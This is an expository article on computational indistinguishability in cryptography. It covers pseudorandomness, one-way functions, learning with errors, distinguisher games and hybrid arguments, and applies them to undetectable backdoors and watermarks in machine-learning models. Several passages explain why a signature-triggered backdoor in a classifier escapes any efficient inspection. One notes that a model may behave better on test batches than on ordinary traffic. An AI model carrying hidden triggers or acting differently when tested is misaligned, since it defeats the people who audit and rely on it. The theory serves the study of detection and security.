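# Computational Indistinguishability and the Security of Watermarks and Backdoors in Machine Learning

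## Samples, statistical distance and hard problems

Two probability distributions are computationally indistinguishable when no efficient algorithm, given a sample from one of them, can guess which one it came from noticeably better than a coin toss would. The idea comes from cryptography. Goldreich (1990), in *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability*, traces it to work by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali in 1982 and credits Andrew Yao with the fully general version, from the same year. Cryptographers use it to define a secure cipher as one for which an eavesdropper with limited computing time cannot tell the encryption of one message from that of another.

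Researchers have since applied the idea to trained machine-learning models. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed how a dishonest training company could put a backdoor into a classifier that nobody with bounded computing time can detect. The backdoor is a secret mechanism that changes the classifier's output after a slight change to its input. Other researchers have used the same idea for watermarks, which are hidden signals that the holder of a key can find in a model's output. Such proofs cover every detection method that runs in reasonable time, including methods nobody has invented yet. However, each proof assumes that some mathematical problem is hard, and nobody has proved that any of these problems is.

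### Distributions and samples

A distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to 1. A sample is one outcome picked according to those probabilities. A coin flip has the outcome heads or tails, but an outcome can also be a very large object. Several familiar objects in machine learning are samples in this sense.

A trained classifier is a sample from a distribution. Training usually starts from random weights and works through randomly collected examples, so two honest runs of the same procedure give different classifiers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore treat training as a randomised algorithm, Train, whose output follows a distribution over classifiers. Each sample is an entire classifier, so a bank that buys one loan-approval model has one sample, however many applicants it scores.

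Text from a language model is a sample from a probability distribution. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the software picks one at random with those probabilities and appends it to the text. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens picked. If the software always picks the most probable token instead, only one text is possible for each prompt.

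The third case is a batch of test queries. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that checks a purchased loan classifier on applications it has held back. A list of 10,000 random applications is one sample from a distribution over such lists. Suppose the inputs that trigger some hidden behaviour have a total probability of one in a billion. Then the batch contains such an input with probability at most 10,000 × 10^(−9), or one in 100,000, so the bank will almost certainly see nothing odd. The randomness of the batch also matters because whoever answers the queries may try to tell a test batch from ordinary traffic and behave better on the test.

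### Total variation distance

The standard measure of how far apart two distributions lie is the total variation distance, also known as statistical distance. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For distributions P and Q over a finite set of outcomes it equals

½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

with the sum over all outcomes x. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. Lecture notes from Princeton University give an equivalent form that is more useful here. Take any function f that maps each outcome to 0 or 1, and compare the probability that f gives 1 on a sample from P with the probability that it gives 1 on a sample from Q. The largest gap that any f achieves is the total variation distance. Such an f is just a test, so the distance measures how well the best possible test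 can do.

The statistical distance between one flip of a fair coin and one flip of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The best test for telling them apart answers "biased" on heads, which happens 60% of the time with the biased coin and 50% of the time with the fair one.

If a sample is instead 100 flips, only the number of heads carries information about which coin was flipped. Counts of 56 or more are more probable under the biased coin than under the fair one, so the best test answers "biased" for those counts. The biased coin produces them in about 82% of runs and the fair coin in about 14%, so the distance is about 0.7. The larger sample makes it possible to distinguish the same two coins fairly reliably. The number of flips needed to reach a given distance grows roughly with the inverse square of the bias, so a coin with heads probability 0.51 requires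 about 10,000 flips to reach 0.7.

### Efficient algorithms and the security parameter

Counting heads takes very little time, but the definition of total variation distance places no limit on a test's running time. A test that needs longer than the age of the universe counts as much as one that needs a second. Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, illustrates why running time matters with a coin that Bob has to call while it is still spinning. The coin's motion already determines the result. If Bob has precise recordings of the motion but no time to process them, he still wins only half the time, but he can conceivably do much better if a powerful computer processes them for him. The coin and Bob's information are the same in both cases, and only the available computing power differs.

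To make "no time to process them" precise, cryptographers define an efficient algorithm as one that runs in probabilistic polynomial time. Such an algorithm may toss coins as it runs, and its number of steps stays below some fixed polynomial in the length of its input. The security parameter n, a number such as a key length, sets the size of the whole problem. By convention the algorithm receives n as a string of n ones, written 1^n, so that "polynomial in the length of the input" means "polynomial in n".

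Polynomial time is the cutoff for efficient computation because polynomials grow much more slowly than exponentials. At n = 128, a procedure with n³ steps takes about two million steps, while one with 2^n steps takes about 3.4 × 10^38. Doubling n multiplies the first number by eight and squares the second. An honest user with a polynomial-time procedure can therefore make an exponential-time attack infeasible by choosing a longer key, with only a modest increase in their own running time. Similarly, a probability is called negligible if it eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p, because an event with that probability remains unlikely even after polynomially many repetitions of the experiment.

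Growth rates make no sense for a single distribution, so the theory works with a family of distributions, called an ensemble, that has one distribution X_n for each value of n. For a classifier, Goldwasser and colleagues write Train(1^n) for the training procedure at size n and suggest reading n as the number of training examples or the dimension of the learning problem.

The asymptotic definition is convenient for proofs, but a theorem about all sufficiently large n does not strictly apply to a bank's model, which has one fixed size. The Princeton notes also give a concrete version, which requires every circuit (a fixed network of logic gates) of size at most T to have a gap of at most ε between the two distributions. This version covers a fixed size, provided someone has worked out T and ε. Goldwasser and colleagues state their theorems in the asymptotic form.

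### A generator that is far from uniform

A pseudorandom generator shows how far statistical and computational indistinguishability can differ. It is an efficient deterministic algorithm that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. Let G be a generator that turns n bits into 2n bits.

There are 2^n seeds, so G has at most 2^n different outputs, while there are 2^(2n) strings of length 2n. Consider a test that accepts a string exactly when some seed produces it. The test accepts every output of G, but it accepts a uniformly random string with probability at most 2^n / 2^(2n) = 2^(−n). The total variation distance between G's output and the uniform distribution is therefore at least 1 − 2^(−n), which is close to the maximum possible distance of 1.

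Running the test can mean trying all 2^n seeds. With n = 10 there are 1,024, which a laptop can try almost instantly. With n = 128, a machine that tried a billion billion seeds per second would need about ten trillion years. The lecture notes for the University of Ottawa's *CSI 5138* (2023) point out that this brute-force search takes exponential effort, and describe the aim of generator design as ruling out any test that does substantially better.

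If a generator meets that aim, no single bit of its output has a substantial bias, no two bits have a substantial correlation, and the majority of any odd number of bits is close to balanced, since an efficient test could check each of these properties. Goldreich warns that the random-number generators in ordinary software have typically passed, at best, an ad hoc collection of statistical tests, which gives no assurance that they will pass another test or be suitable for another application.

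It is an open question whether any generator passes every efficient test, and looking for an example other than a generator does not avoid the question. Goldreich's 1990 note proves that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if there are two distributions that are statistically far apart, computationally indistinguishable, and efficient to sample from. Without any unproven assumption, a counting argument gives pairs that meet the first two conditions, but at least one distribution in each such pair cannot be sampled efficiently, so the pair is useless to anyone who has to produce a classifier or a text.

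### One-way functions and what they give

The weakest assumption in common use is that one-way functions exist. A function f is one-way if f(x) is easy to compute from x, but every efficient algorithm given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible probability of finding an input with the same output. The Ottawa notes give a simple candidate in which each output bit is the majority of five input bits, whose positions are picked at random when f is chosen.

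Nobody has proved that this function, or any other, is one-way. Such a proof would also settle a major open question by showing that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. A proof that P differs from NP might not be enough to show that one-way functions exist, because it would establish only that some inputs are hard, whereas cryptography needs random inputs to be hard.

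One-way functions exist if and only if pseudorandom generators exist. One direction follows from the counting above. Suppose a generator G doubles the length of its input. Then an algorithm that inverts G can be used to distinguish G's outputs from random strings. We run the algorithm on a string and check whether G maps the seed it returns to that string. This check succeeds often on outputs of G and almost never on random strings, so a good generator must be hard to invert.

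The other direction is much harder to prove in general, but the proof is short when f is one-to-one and preserves the length of its input. It uses a hard-core bit b(s), which is easy to compute from s but which no efficient algorithm can guess correctly from f(s) noticeably more than half the time. Every one-way function can be modified slightly to have one. The generator outputs f(s) followed by b(s). For a random s, f(s) is uniformly random because f permutes the strings of each length, and b(s) looks random to efficient algorithms because they cannot predict it from f(s). This turns n bits into n + 1. Feeding the first n bits back in repeatedly, and keeping the extra bit each time, gives an output of any polynomial length.

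A pseudorandom function is a family of functions f_s, one for each seed s. An efficient algorithm that can query the function on inputs of its choice cannot tell f_s with a random seed from a truly random function. Writing down a random function on 128-bit inputs would take a table with 2^128 rows. A pseudorandom function replaces the table with a 128-bit seed, and two people who share the seed can compute the same random-looking value for any input without communicating again.

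The classic construction builds a pseudorandom function from a length-doubling generator G. It uses a binary tree with the seed at the root. Applying G to the string at any node produces the strings for its two children, with the first half going to the left child and the second half to the right. The bits of the function's input specify left and right turns from the root, and the output is the string at the leaf where they lead. A 128-bit input takes 128 calls to G, since the rest of the tree doesn't need to be computed.

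Digital signatures can also be built from one-way functions alone. A key-generation algorithm produces a secret signing key and a public verification key. The signing key turns a message into a signature, and anyone with the verification key can check the result. The scheme is unforgeable if a polynomial-time attacker, who may request signatures on messages of their choice, has only a negligible chance of producing a valid message–signature pair that they did not receive. Anyone can therefore recognise a valid pair, but only the holder of the signing key can feasibly produce new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues use valid pairs as the trigger for a backdoor.

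### Learning with errors

Some constructions need a specific hard problem with more structure than a general one-way function offers. The one that matters most here is learning with errors, which asks for the solution of linear equations that are all slightly wrong. Arithmetic runs modulo some number p, so that results wrap around like hours on a clock. With p = 17 and two unknowns, an instance might read

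4x + 10y ≈ 12, 2x + 7y ≈ 6, 13x + y ≈ 10 (mod 17).

The secret is x = 3, y = 5, and the right-hand sides are off by 1, −1 and 0. This example is small enough to solve by trying all 289 possibilities. The general problem has n unknowns, uniformly random coefficients, and errors drawn from a narrow bell-shaped distribution around zero.

Without the errors, Gaussian elimination solves the system quickly by adding and subtracting equations until one unknown remains. With the errors, each combination of equations also combines their errors, and by the time one unknown remains, the accumulated error hides its value. *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (Regev, 2024), the current version of a result from 2005, works this out for p = 2, known as learning parity with noise. Elimination gives a guess for one bit of the secret that is better than a coin toss by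 only an exponentially small amount in n, so one would have to repeat it exponentially many times.

A polynomial number of equations is enough to determine the secret, but the best algorithm Regev reports for the general problem takes 2^(O(n)) steps to find it. He also proves that distinguishing such equations from equations with uniformly random right-hand sides is as hard as solving them. This makes the problem convenient for the theory, because it directly provides a pair of distributions that are statistically far apart and, if the problem is hard, indistinguishable to any efficient algorithm.

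The main reason to believe that learning with errors is hard is its link to lattices. A lattice is the regular grid of points formed by whole-number combinations of some basis vectors, and finding its short vectors seems very difficult in high dimensions. As *Beyond LWE* (2026) explains, the noisy right-hand sides describe a point near a hidden lattice point, and the errors are the gap between them. Regev's theorem says that if the typical error is large enough (above roughly 2√n), an efficient algorithm for random instances of learning with errors would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating two much-studied short-vector problems on every lattice, including the hardest ones. Regev acknowledged that the only evidence that these problems are hard for quantum computers was that no known quantum algorithm for them outperformed the classical ones. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable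 Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) still describes them as believed hard even for quantum computers.

The theorem's reduction, however, is quantum. Chris Peikert's later classical version covers only one of the two lattice problems and needs an exponentially large p unless one assumes that a non-standard variant is hard. The theorem does not cover p = 2, so learning parity with noise must be assumed hard separately. Practical schemes also often take shortcuts, such as using a secret made of small numbers. *Beyond LWE* notes that a secret with the same distribution as the errors is provably safe under suitable conditions, but that the exact distributions in concrete schemes still need to be checked one by one.

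## The game between a sender and a distinguisher

Cryptographers define computational indistinguishability through a game about two distributions, X_0 and X_1. Both parties know how each distribution arises. One round has four steps:

1. The sender (some texts say "challenger") flips a fair coin to get a secret bit b, which is 0 or 1.
2. The sender draws one sample x from X_b and hands it over.
3. The distinguisher, which is an algorithm, computes on x and outputs a guess of 0 or 1.
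4. The distinguisher wins if its guess equals b.

The distinguisher does not receive b or the random choices used to generate x. It may run any computation within its time limit, and if the two distributions are easy to sample from, it can draw its own samples to compare with x. A distinguisher that ignores x wins half the time.

### Two formulas for advantage

Let p_0 be the probability that the distinguisher outputs 1 when b = 0, and p_1 the probability that it outputs 1 when b = 1. Its advantage is |p_1 − p_0|. This formula doesn't mention winning, but Goldreich, in *Computational Randomness*, a survey from 1987/88, points out that one can read the output bit as a guess about where the sample came from. The probability of a correct guess is then

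Pr[win] = Pr[b = 0] × Pr[output 0 | b = 0] + Pr[b = 1] × Pr[output 1 | b = 1]

= ½ × (1 − p_0) + ½ × p_1

= ½ + ½ × (p_1 − p_0).

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives 2 Pr[win] − 1 = p_1 − p_0, so the advantage also equals |2 Pr[win] − 1|.

An advantage of 0.1 therefore means a win rate of 55%. For example, with the fair coin and the 60% coin from the previous section, the distinguisher that outputs 1 on heads has p_0 = 0.5 and p_1 = 0.6, so it wins 55% of rounds. With 100 flips per sample, the best test has p_0 ≈ 0.14 and p_1 ≈ 0.82, and it wins about 84% of rounds. The definition uses an absolute value because a distinguisher that wins only 45% of rounds is as useful as one that wins 55%, since anyone can reverse its guesses.

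The win-rate formula depends on the sender's coin being fair. Suppose instead that one model in a thousand has a backdoor. An inspector who declares every model clean is right 99.9% of the time, but p_0 = p_1 = 0, so the inspector's advantage is 0. The difference p_1 − p_0 does not depend on how common backdoors are.

### The best distinguisher without a time limit

The previous section stated without proof that the largest gap any test can achieve is the total variation distance. To see why, let D(x) be the probability that the distinguisher outputs 1 on the sample x. Then

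p_1 − p_0 = Σ D(x) × (X_1(x) − X_0(x)),

with the sum over all outcomes x. Each D(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is largest when D(x) is 1 wherever X_1(x) exceeds X_0(x) and 0 everywhere else. The sum then consists of all the positive differences. Since both distributions add up to 1, the positive and negative differences cancel, and the positive ones make up half of Σ |X_1(x) − X_0(x)|. That is the total variation distance. Reversing the roles of the two distributions gives the same maximum, and the optimal distinguisher needs no coin tosses.

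The optimal rule is to guess whichever distribution is more likely to produce x. It may be very hard to follow in practice. For a pseudorandom generator, following it means finding out whether any seed produces x.

### Negligible functions

Requiring efficient distinguishers to have an advantage of exactly 0 would be too strict. Let G be a generator that turns n bits into 2n bits. Given a string x, a distinguisher can pick one seed at random, run G on it, and output 1 if the result equals x. It outputs 1 with probability at least 2^(−n) if x came from G, but only 2^(−2n) if x is uniformly random. This distinguisher has a positive advantage against every such generator, although the advantage is far too small to be useful.

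The definition therefore allows negligible advantages, meaning those that eventually stay below 1/n^c for every c > 0.

| Function | Negligible? | Value at n = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−n) | yes | 3 × 10^(−39) |
| n^(−log₂ n) | yes | 2 × 10^(−15) |
| 2^(−√n) | yes | 4 × 10^(−4) |
| 1/n^10 | no | 8 × 10^(−22) |
| the constant 10^(−30) | no | 10^(−30) |

The function 1/n^10 is not negligible because it never drops below 1/n^11. At n = 128 it is still much smaller than 2^(−√n), which is negligible but falls below 1/n^10 only when n passes about 20,500. The word "negligible" describes how fast a function shrinks as n grows, not its value at any one key length. A function that equals 2^(−n) for even n and 1/n for odd n isn't negligible either, since an attack that works for every odd key length is a real attack.

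Negligible functions are convenient in proofs because the sum of two of them is negligible, and so is a negligible function times a polynomial. By contrast, Goldreich notes that an event with probability 1/p(n), for some polynomial p, is almost certain to occur after a polynomial number of attempts.

### The formal definition

Goldwasser (2002), in *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography*, gives the definition in its standard form. Two ensembles X = {X_n} and Y = {Y_n} are computationally indistinguishable if for every probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm D and every c > 0 there is an N such that, for all n > N,

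|Pr[D(X_n) = 1] − Pr[D(Y_n) = 1]| < 1/n^c.

In other words, every efficient distinguisher has negligible advantage.

Because "there is an N" comes after "for every D", each distinguisher may have its own threshold N. No single threshold could work for all distinguishers when the two distributions are statistically far apart. For example, an algorithm can have a built-in table of all 2^128 outputs of the generator G for n = 128. The table's size is fixed, so the algorithm still counts as polynomial-time. It wins almost every round at n = 128, but the definition only requires its advantage to become negligible at larger n.

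Some pairs of distributions meet the definition simply because they are almost identical. Goldwasser's example compares the uniform distribution on n-bit strings with a copy in which the all-zeros string has probability 1/2^(n+1) and the all-ones string has probability 3/2^(n+1). The statistical distance between them is 2^(−(n+1)), so even a distinguisher with unlimited computing power has only a negligible advantage with one sample.

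Goldwasser also points out that the definition makes no sense for a single string, since the string could have come from either distribution. Kolmogorov complexity, an older measure of randomness, does apply to single strings. It is the length of the string's shortest description. However, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali observe in *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986) that no algorithm can decide which strings are random in this sense, so the measure does not help in building generators. Indistinguishability is a property of two procedures for producing strings (or classifiers), and no individual string or classifier can have it.

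### A fixed list of tests

Passing one fixed test is much easier than passing all efficient tests. If a "generator" outputs its random n-bit seed twice in a row, any test that reads only the first half of the output has an advantage of exactly 0. But a test that accepts when the two halves match will accept every output of the generator, and will accept a random string with probability only 2^(−n). More realistic generators can fail in the same way. A linear congruential generator computes each number from the previous one by the rule x_(j+1) = a × x_j + b (mod m). Its statistical properties have been studied extensively, but Goldreich and colleagues note that the next number is easy to compute from the preceding ones, even without knowing a, b, m or the starting value.

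Adding more tests to the list doesn't fix this. Given any t tests, each string corresponds to a point in t-dimensional space whose coordinates are the probabilities that the tests accept it. The average of these points over all strings gives the acceptance probabilities for a uniformly random string. By a theorem of Carathéodory, this average equals a weighted average of at most t + 1 of the points. Using those weights as probabilities for the corresponding strings gives a distribution that every test on the list accepts exactly as often as it accepts uniformly random strings. For 15 tests, for example, 16 strings are enough.

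The same idea works against all efficient algorithms at once. In *Computational Indistinguishability*, Goldreich and Meyer prove that a distribution can be indistinguishable from uniform even if the number of strings it is supported on grows arbitrarily slowly, as long as that number is unbounded. One can build such a distribution by listing all efficient algorithms and, for each length n, choosing strings that fool the first t(n) of them, where t(n) grows slowly without limit. Each algorithm is among the first t(n) once n is large enough, and from then on its advantage is 0.

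Anyone who has the list of strings can still recognise these distributions easily. For each n, a polynomial-size circuit can contain the t(n) + 1 strings and output 1 exactly when it receives one of them, which gives it an advantage close to 1. Goldreich and Meyer's result therefore separates the uniform and non-uniform versions of the definition. In the uniform version, the distinguisher is one algorithm that works for all n. In the non-uniform version, it is a family of polynomial-size circuits, one for each n, and there need not be an efficient way to find these circuits.

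Non-uniform indistinguishability is the stronger guarantee. It covers an attacker who has spent unlimited time preparing for a particular key length, as long as the result fits in a polynomial-size circuit. But proving it generally requires assuming that the underlying problem is also hard for such circuits.

### Games with an oracle

A random function on 128-bit inputs is too large to hand over as a sample, so in the game for pseudorandom functions, the distinguisher queries an oracle that returns the function's value on each input. If b = 1, the sender picks a random seed s and answers each query x with f_s(x). If b = 0, the sender answers with R(x), where R is a truly random function. The sender can generate R during the game by picking a random answer for each new input and recording it, so that a repeated query gets the same answer.

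The distinguisher may choose each query in light of the earlier answers, and in the end it outputs a guess. The family is pseudorandom if, for every efficient D,

|Pr[D^(f_s)(1^n) = 1] − Pr[D^R(1^n) = 1]|

is negligible. The superscript names the function that answers the queries, and the probabilities are over the random choice of s, R and D's own coin tosses. Since D runs in polynomial time, it can make only polynomially many queries.

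A distinguisher's advantage can depend on how many queries it makes. Let f_s(x) = s ⊕ x, the bitwise exclusive-or of x and a uniformly random n-bit string s. The answer to a single query is uniformly random, so one query gives no advantage. But for two different inputs x and y, f_s(x) ⊕ f_s(y) always equals x ⊕ y. A random function has this property with probability 2^(−n), so two queries are enough to win almost every time.

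Whether the distinguisher can adapt its queries also matters. Suppose we change a good pseudorandom function g_s at one point, so that it returns all zeros on the input u = g_s(0). A distinguisher that fixes its list of queries in advance has almost no chance of including u. An adaptive one queries 0, receives u, queries u, and receives all zeros. A distinguisher can query a trained classifier in the same way, and a backdoor trigger, like u, is a rare input on which the output changes.

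Goldreich and colleagues, who introduced pseudorandom functions, compare their test to the Turing test. Their paper opens with a remark by Alan Turing about a small program on a Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to a new number. They also give an equivalent game, framed as an exam. After making its queries, the algorithm names a new input x and receives f_s(x) and a random string in random order. If the family is pseudorandom, the algorithm cannot tell which is which noticeably better than by tossing a coin, so it cannot compute f_s(x) either.

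### Encryption and semantic security

The game originated in work on public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. The leading public-key systems of the time, such as RSA, always encrypted a given message the same way under a given key. An eavesdropper who expected either "buy" or "sell" could encrypt both words and see which result matched the intercepted ciphertext.

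In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) set out to build an encryption scheme whose ciphertexts reveal nothing about the message. Mental poker, a card game played over the telephone with encrypted cards, needs this secrecy because leaking even a card's colour would spoil the game. Richard Lipton had shown that an earlier scheme leaked one bit about hidden cards.

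Their solution was to randomise encryption. The public key consists of a number N, the product of two secret primes, and a number y that is not a square modulo either prime. To encrypt the bit 0, the sender picks a random x that shares no factor with N and sends x² mod N. To encrypt 1, the sender sends y × x² mod N. In a toy example with N = 77, y = 76 and x = 5, the encryption of 0 is 25 and the encryption of 1 is 52. The receiver knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and that squares not divisible by 7 leave a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 modulo 7. Since 25 leaves 4 and 52 leaves 3, the receiver decrypts them as 0 and 1. For large N, nobody knows an efficient way to do this without the factors, and the scheme's security depends on the assumption that none exists.

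The full version of Goldwasser and Micali's paper, *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), defines security through two attackers. A message-finder receives the public key and looks for two messages. A line-tapper then receives the public key and an encryption of one of the two, and tries to tell which it is. The scheme is secure if no efficient message-finder has a noticeable chance of finding a pair that an efficient line-tapper can distinguish with advantage above 1/P(n), for any polynomial P. Distinguishable pairs may exist, provided they are infeasible to find. Both attackers are circuits, so the definition is non-uniform.

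Goldwasser and Micali give a second definition, semantic security, which is closer to what users want from encryption. Let f(m) be some piece of information about the message m. Without the ciphertext, the attacker's best strategy is to guess the most likely value of f(m). For example, if 90% of messages are "yes", an attacker who always guesses that the message is "yes" is right 90% of the time. A scheme is semantically secure if seeing the ciphertext raises the attacker's success rate by at most a negligible amount, even when the attacker picks f after seeing the public key. This is a version of Claude Shannon's perfect secrecy for attackers with limited computing time. It avoids the main drawback of perfect secrecy, which Shannon proved requires a shared secret as long as the total information content of the messages.

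Goldwasser and Micali prove that indistinguishable encryptions imply semantic security. Suppose a circuit C guesses f(m) from the ciphertext with a success rate ε above the baseline. If C's outputs had nearly the same distribution for every message, they would carry almost no information about m, and C could not beat the baseline. So for any fixed reference message, there must be other messages for which C outputs some value v with a noticeably different frequency than it does for the reference. The proof shows that these messages have a combined probability of more than ε/10. A message-finder can therefore locate one by drawing random messages and running C on their encryptions. The line-tapper then checks whether C outputs v. Neither the message-finder nor the line-tapper has to compute f, so the theorem holds even for functions that no algorithm can compute.

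The converse is simpler, provided the attacker may also choose the distribution of messages after seeing the public key. Suppose a line-tapper can distinguish m_0 from m_1 with advantage ε. Let the message m be m_0 or m_1 with equal probability, and let f(m_0) = 0 and f(m_1) = 1. The baseline probability of guessing f(m) is ½, and the line-tapper (with its guesses reversed if necessary) guesses it with probability ½ + ε/2.

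### A distinguisher that holds the key

In each round of the game, the sender generates fresh keys, and the distinguisher receives only the public key and the ciphertext. The receiver in Goldwasser and Micali's scheme also has the private key, which lets it tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 quickly and without error. The receiver's success therefore doesn't contradict the definition, which covers every efficient algorithm that is given only the distinguisher's inputs.

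For any 128-bit seed s, there is an efficient distinguisher with s built in that queries the oracle on one input and checks whether the answer equals f_s of that input. It wins whenever the sender picks s, which happens with probability 2^(−128). This limit also applies to non-uniform distinguishers, because their circuits may depend on n but not on the sender's choice of seed, and a polynomial-size circuit can contain only polynomially many of the 2^n seeds.

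The argument would fail if everyone used the same seed for a given n, since a circuit could then contain that seed and win every round. It would also fail if key generation produced only a small number of keys. Goldwasser and Micali note that an attacker could then run the key generator until it produced the victim's public key, together with its secret. They rule this out by requiring the generator to pick uniformly from all possible keys.

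If a seed leaks, anyone can run the one-query check above, and indistinguishability is lost completely. Watermarks also depend on a secret key. The owner's detector is an efficient distinguisher that uses the key, so a watermark can be undetectable only to people without it.

### Pseudorandomness and Goldreich's pairs

In November 1982, *Theory and Applications of Trapdoor Functions* (Yao, 1982) applied the idea well beyond encryption. Yao aimed to develop a new information theory based on the information that a feasible computation can extract. Yao defined a distribution as pseudorandom if no polynomial-time test can distinguish it from the uniform distribution.

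Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali had proposed a condition that looks weaker than indistinguishability. A generator passes their next-bit test if no efficient algorithm that sees the first i bits of an output can predict bit i + 1 noticeably better than a coin toss. Yao showed that the two conditions are equivalent. A predictor is easy to turn into a distinguisher, which outputs 1 when the prediction is correct. On uniformly random strings this happens exactly half the time, so a predictor that is right with probability ½ + ε on the generator's output gives an advantage of ε. Turning an arbitrary distinguisher into a predictor is harder and uses a chain of distributions that mix generator output with random bits.

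The harder half of the theorem in Goldreich's 1990 note builds a pseudorandom generator from any two efficiently samplable distributions, X_0 and X_1, that are statistically far apart but computationally indistinguishable. The proof compares (b, x), the sender's secret bit and the sample, with (B, x), where B is a new coin flip independent of x. To tell these apart, an efficient algorithm would have to notice whether the bit matches the sample, and it could then win the original game.

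However, (B, x) has more entropy than (b, x). If the distance between X_0 and X_1 is close to 1, then x almost completely determines b, so including b adds almost no entropy, while including B adds a full bit. To an efficient algorithm, (b, x) therefore appears to have about one bit more entropy than it does. In his note, Goldreich calls this false entropy and applies a result by Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby, which uses random hash functions to turn any efficiently samplable distribution with false entropy into a pseudorandom generator.

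The distance between the original two distributions may be only about 1/n^c for some constant c. Goldreich therefore first replaces each sample with n^(2c+1) independent samples from the same distribution, which brings the distance close to 1. This step works only if the two distributions remain indistinguishable to an algorithm that receives all these samples at once.

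## Many samples, reductions and how small an advantage must be

Like Goldreich's construction, encryption needs indistinguishability to hold for many samples at once, because an eavesdropper usually intercepts more than one message. The hybrid argument shows that a distinguisher's advantage grows at most in proportion to the number of samples, as long as both distributions are easy to sample from.

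### The hybrid argument

Suppose the sender flips one bit b and hands over k independent samples, all from X_b. Let D be a distinguisher for this game. To bound its advantage, we look at lists that mix the two distributions. Let H_i be a list whose first i samples come from X_1 and whose other k − i samples come from X_0. For k = 3 there are four such lists:

- H_0 = (X_0, X_0, X_0)
- H_1 = (X_1, X_0, X_0)
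- H_2 = (X_1, X_1, X_0)
- H_3 = (X_1, X_1, X_1)

The sender only ever hands over H_0 or H_k, but D is an algorithm, so we can also run it on the mixed lists. Let q_i be the probability that D outputs 1 on H_i. The advantage of D is |q_k − q_0|, and

q_k − q_0 = (q_1 − q_0) + (q_2 − q_1) + … + (q_k − q_(k−1)),

because the intermediate terms cancel. By the triangle inequality, |q_k − q_0| is at most the sum of the k absolute differences. If each difference is at most δ, the advantage is at most kδ.

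Neighbouring lists differ in only one position, so we can turn D into a distinguisher D' for a single sample x:

1. D' picks a position i between 1 and k at random.
2. It draws i − 1 samples from X_1 and k − i samples from X_0.
3. It puts x between them, at position i, and runs D on the whole list.
4. It outputs whatever D outputs.

The list is H_(i−1) if x came from X_0 and H_i if x came from X_1. Averaging over i gives D' an advantage of |q_k − q_0|/k on one sample, which is exactly 1/k of the advantage of D on k samples.

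For example, suppose no feasible distinguisher has an advantage above 2^(−40) on one sample. With 2^20 samples, about a million, the advantage is at most 2^20 × 2^(−40) = 2^(−20), or about one in a million. The single-sample bound must hold for D', which takes longer than D because it also draws a million samples. With 2^40 samples, the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the advantage.

Showing that each neighbouring pair of lists is indistinguishable and adding up the gaps is enough when k is fixed, but k usually grows with n, and then this argument can fail. Suppose the gap between H_(i−1) and H_i is 1 when n = i and 0 for every other n. For each fixed i this gap is negligible, since it is 0 for all n > i. But if k is at least n, then at every n some neighbouring pair has a gap of 1. Picking i at random avoids the problem, because D' is a single algorithm whose advantage accounts for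 all the positions at once.

The same method works for any two distributions connected by a chain of intermediate ones. *Hybrid Arguments* (Kang, 2014) applies it to oracles as well as samples, and requires the number of hybrids to be polynomial in n, because with 2^n hybrids, a gap of 2^(−n) at each step could add up to 1. Proofs can also nest hybrid arguments, using one to justify a single step of another. *Mechanizing Nested Hybrid Arguments* (Larsen and Schürmann, 2025) formalises such proofs in Rocq, a program that checks each step of a proof.

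### Why the samples must be easy to produce

D' needs samples from both distributions to fill the other positions. If X_0 and X_1 can be sampled efficiently, it can generate them itself. A circuit doesn't need a sampling procedure, because some fixed choice of i and of the other k − 1 samples works at least as well as the average choice and can be built in. Fixing inputs doesn't make a circuit larger, so *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration* (Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan, 2024) can state the bound kδ for circuits of the same size as in the single-sample case.

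When neither condition holds, the conclusion can be false. For any polynomially bounded k, Goldreich and Sudan (1998), in *Computational Indistinguishability: A Sample Hierarchy*, construct a distribution that efficient algorithms cannot distinguish from uniform with k samples but can distinguish with k + 1. For k = 1, each sample is a random point (x, y) on a line y = ax + b over a finite field with 2^n elements. A single point lies on 2^n lines, one for each slope, so it reveals very little about b. Two points determine the line, so the distinguisher can solve for b. Goldreich and Sudan choose the line so that b lies in the first half of the field. For two uniformly random points, b would lie there only half the time, so checking b gives an advantage of about ½. For larger k, a polynomial of degree k replaces the line.

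For each n, a and b are chosen so that the first few algorithms in a list of all algorithms fail on one sample, much as in Goldreich and Meyer's construction. No efficient algorithm can find these coefficients, so D' cannot produce a second point on the line, and the hybrid argument fails. A circuit with a and b built in needs only one point, since it can check whether y = ax + b.

Samples that share a secret cause a similar problem, even when they are easy to generate. For the function f_s(x) = s ⊕ x from the previous section, one input–output pair looks random, but two pairs with the same s are enough to distinguish the function from a random one. D' can generate pairs with its own secret, but not with the sender's s. Texts from one watermarked language model usually share a key, so a proof that one text is indistinguishable from ordinary output doesn't automatically extend to a thousand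 texts. The definition of an undetectable watermark therefore has to let the distinguisher see many outputs under the same key.

### Proofs by reduction

The hybrid argument is an example of a reduction, a proof that turns one algorithm into another. Most security proofs are reductions. They show that if some algorithm distinguishes two distributions with advantage ε in time t, then another algorithm solves a problem presumed to be hard with advantage ε' in time t'. If no algorithm can solve the problem that well in time t', no such distinguisher exists. The proof establishes only this implication, and the hardness of the problem remains an assumption.

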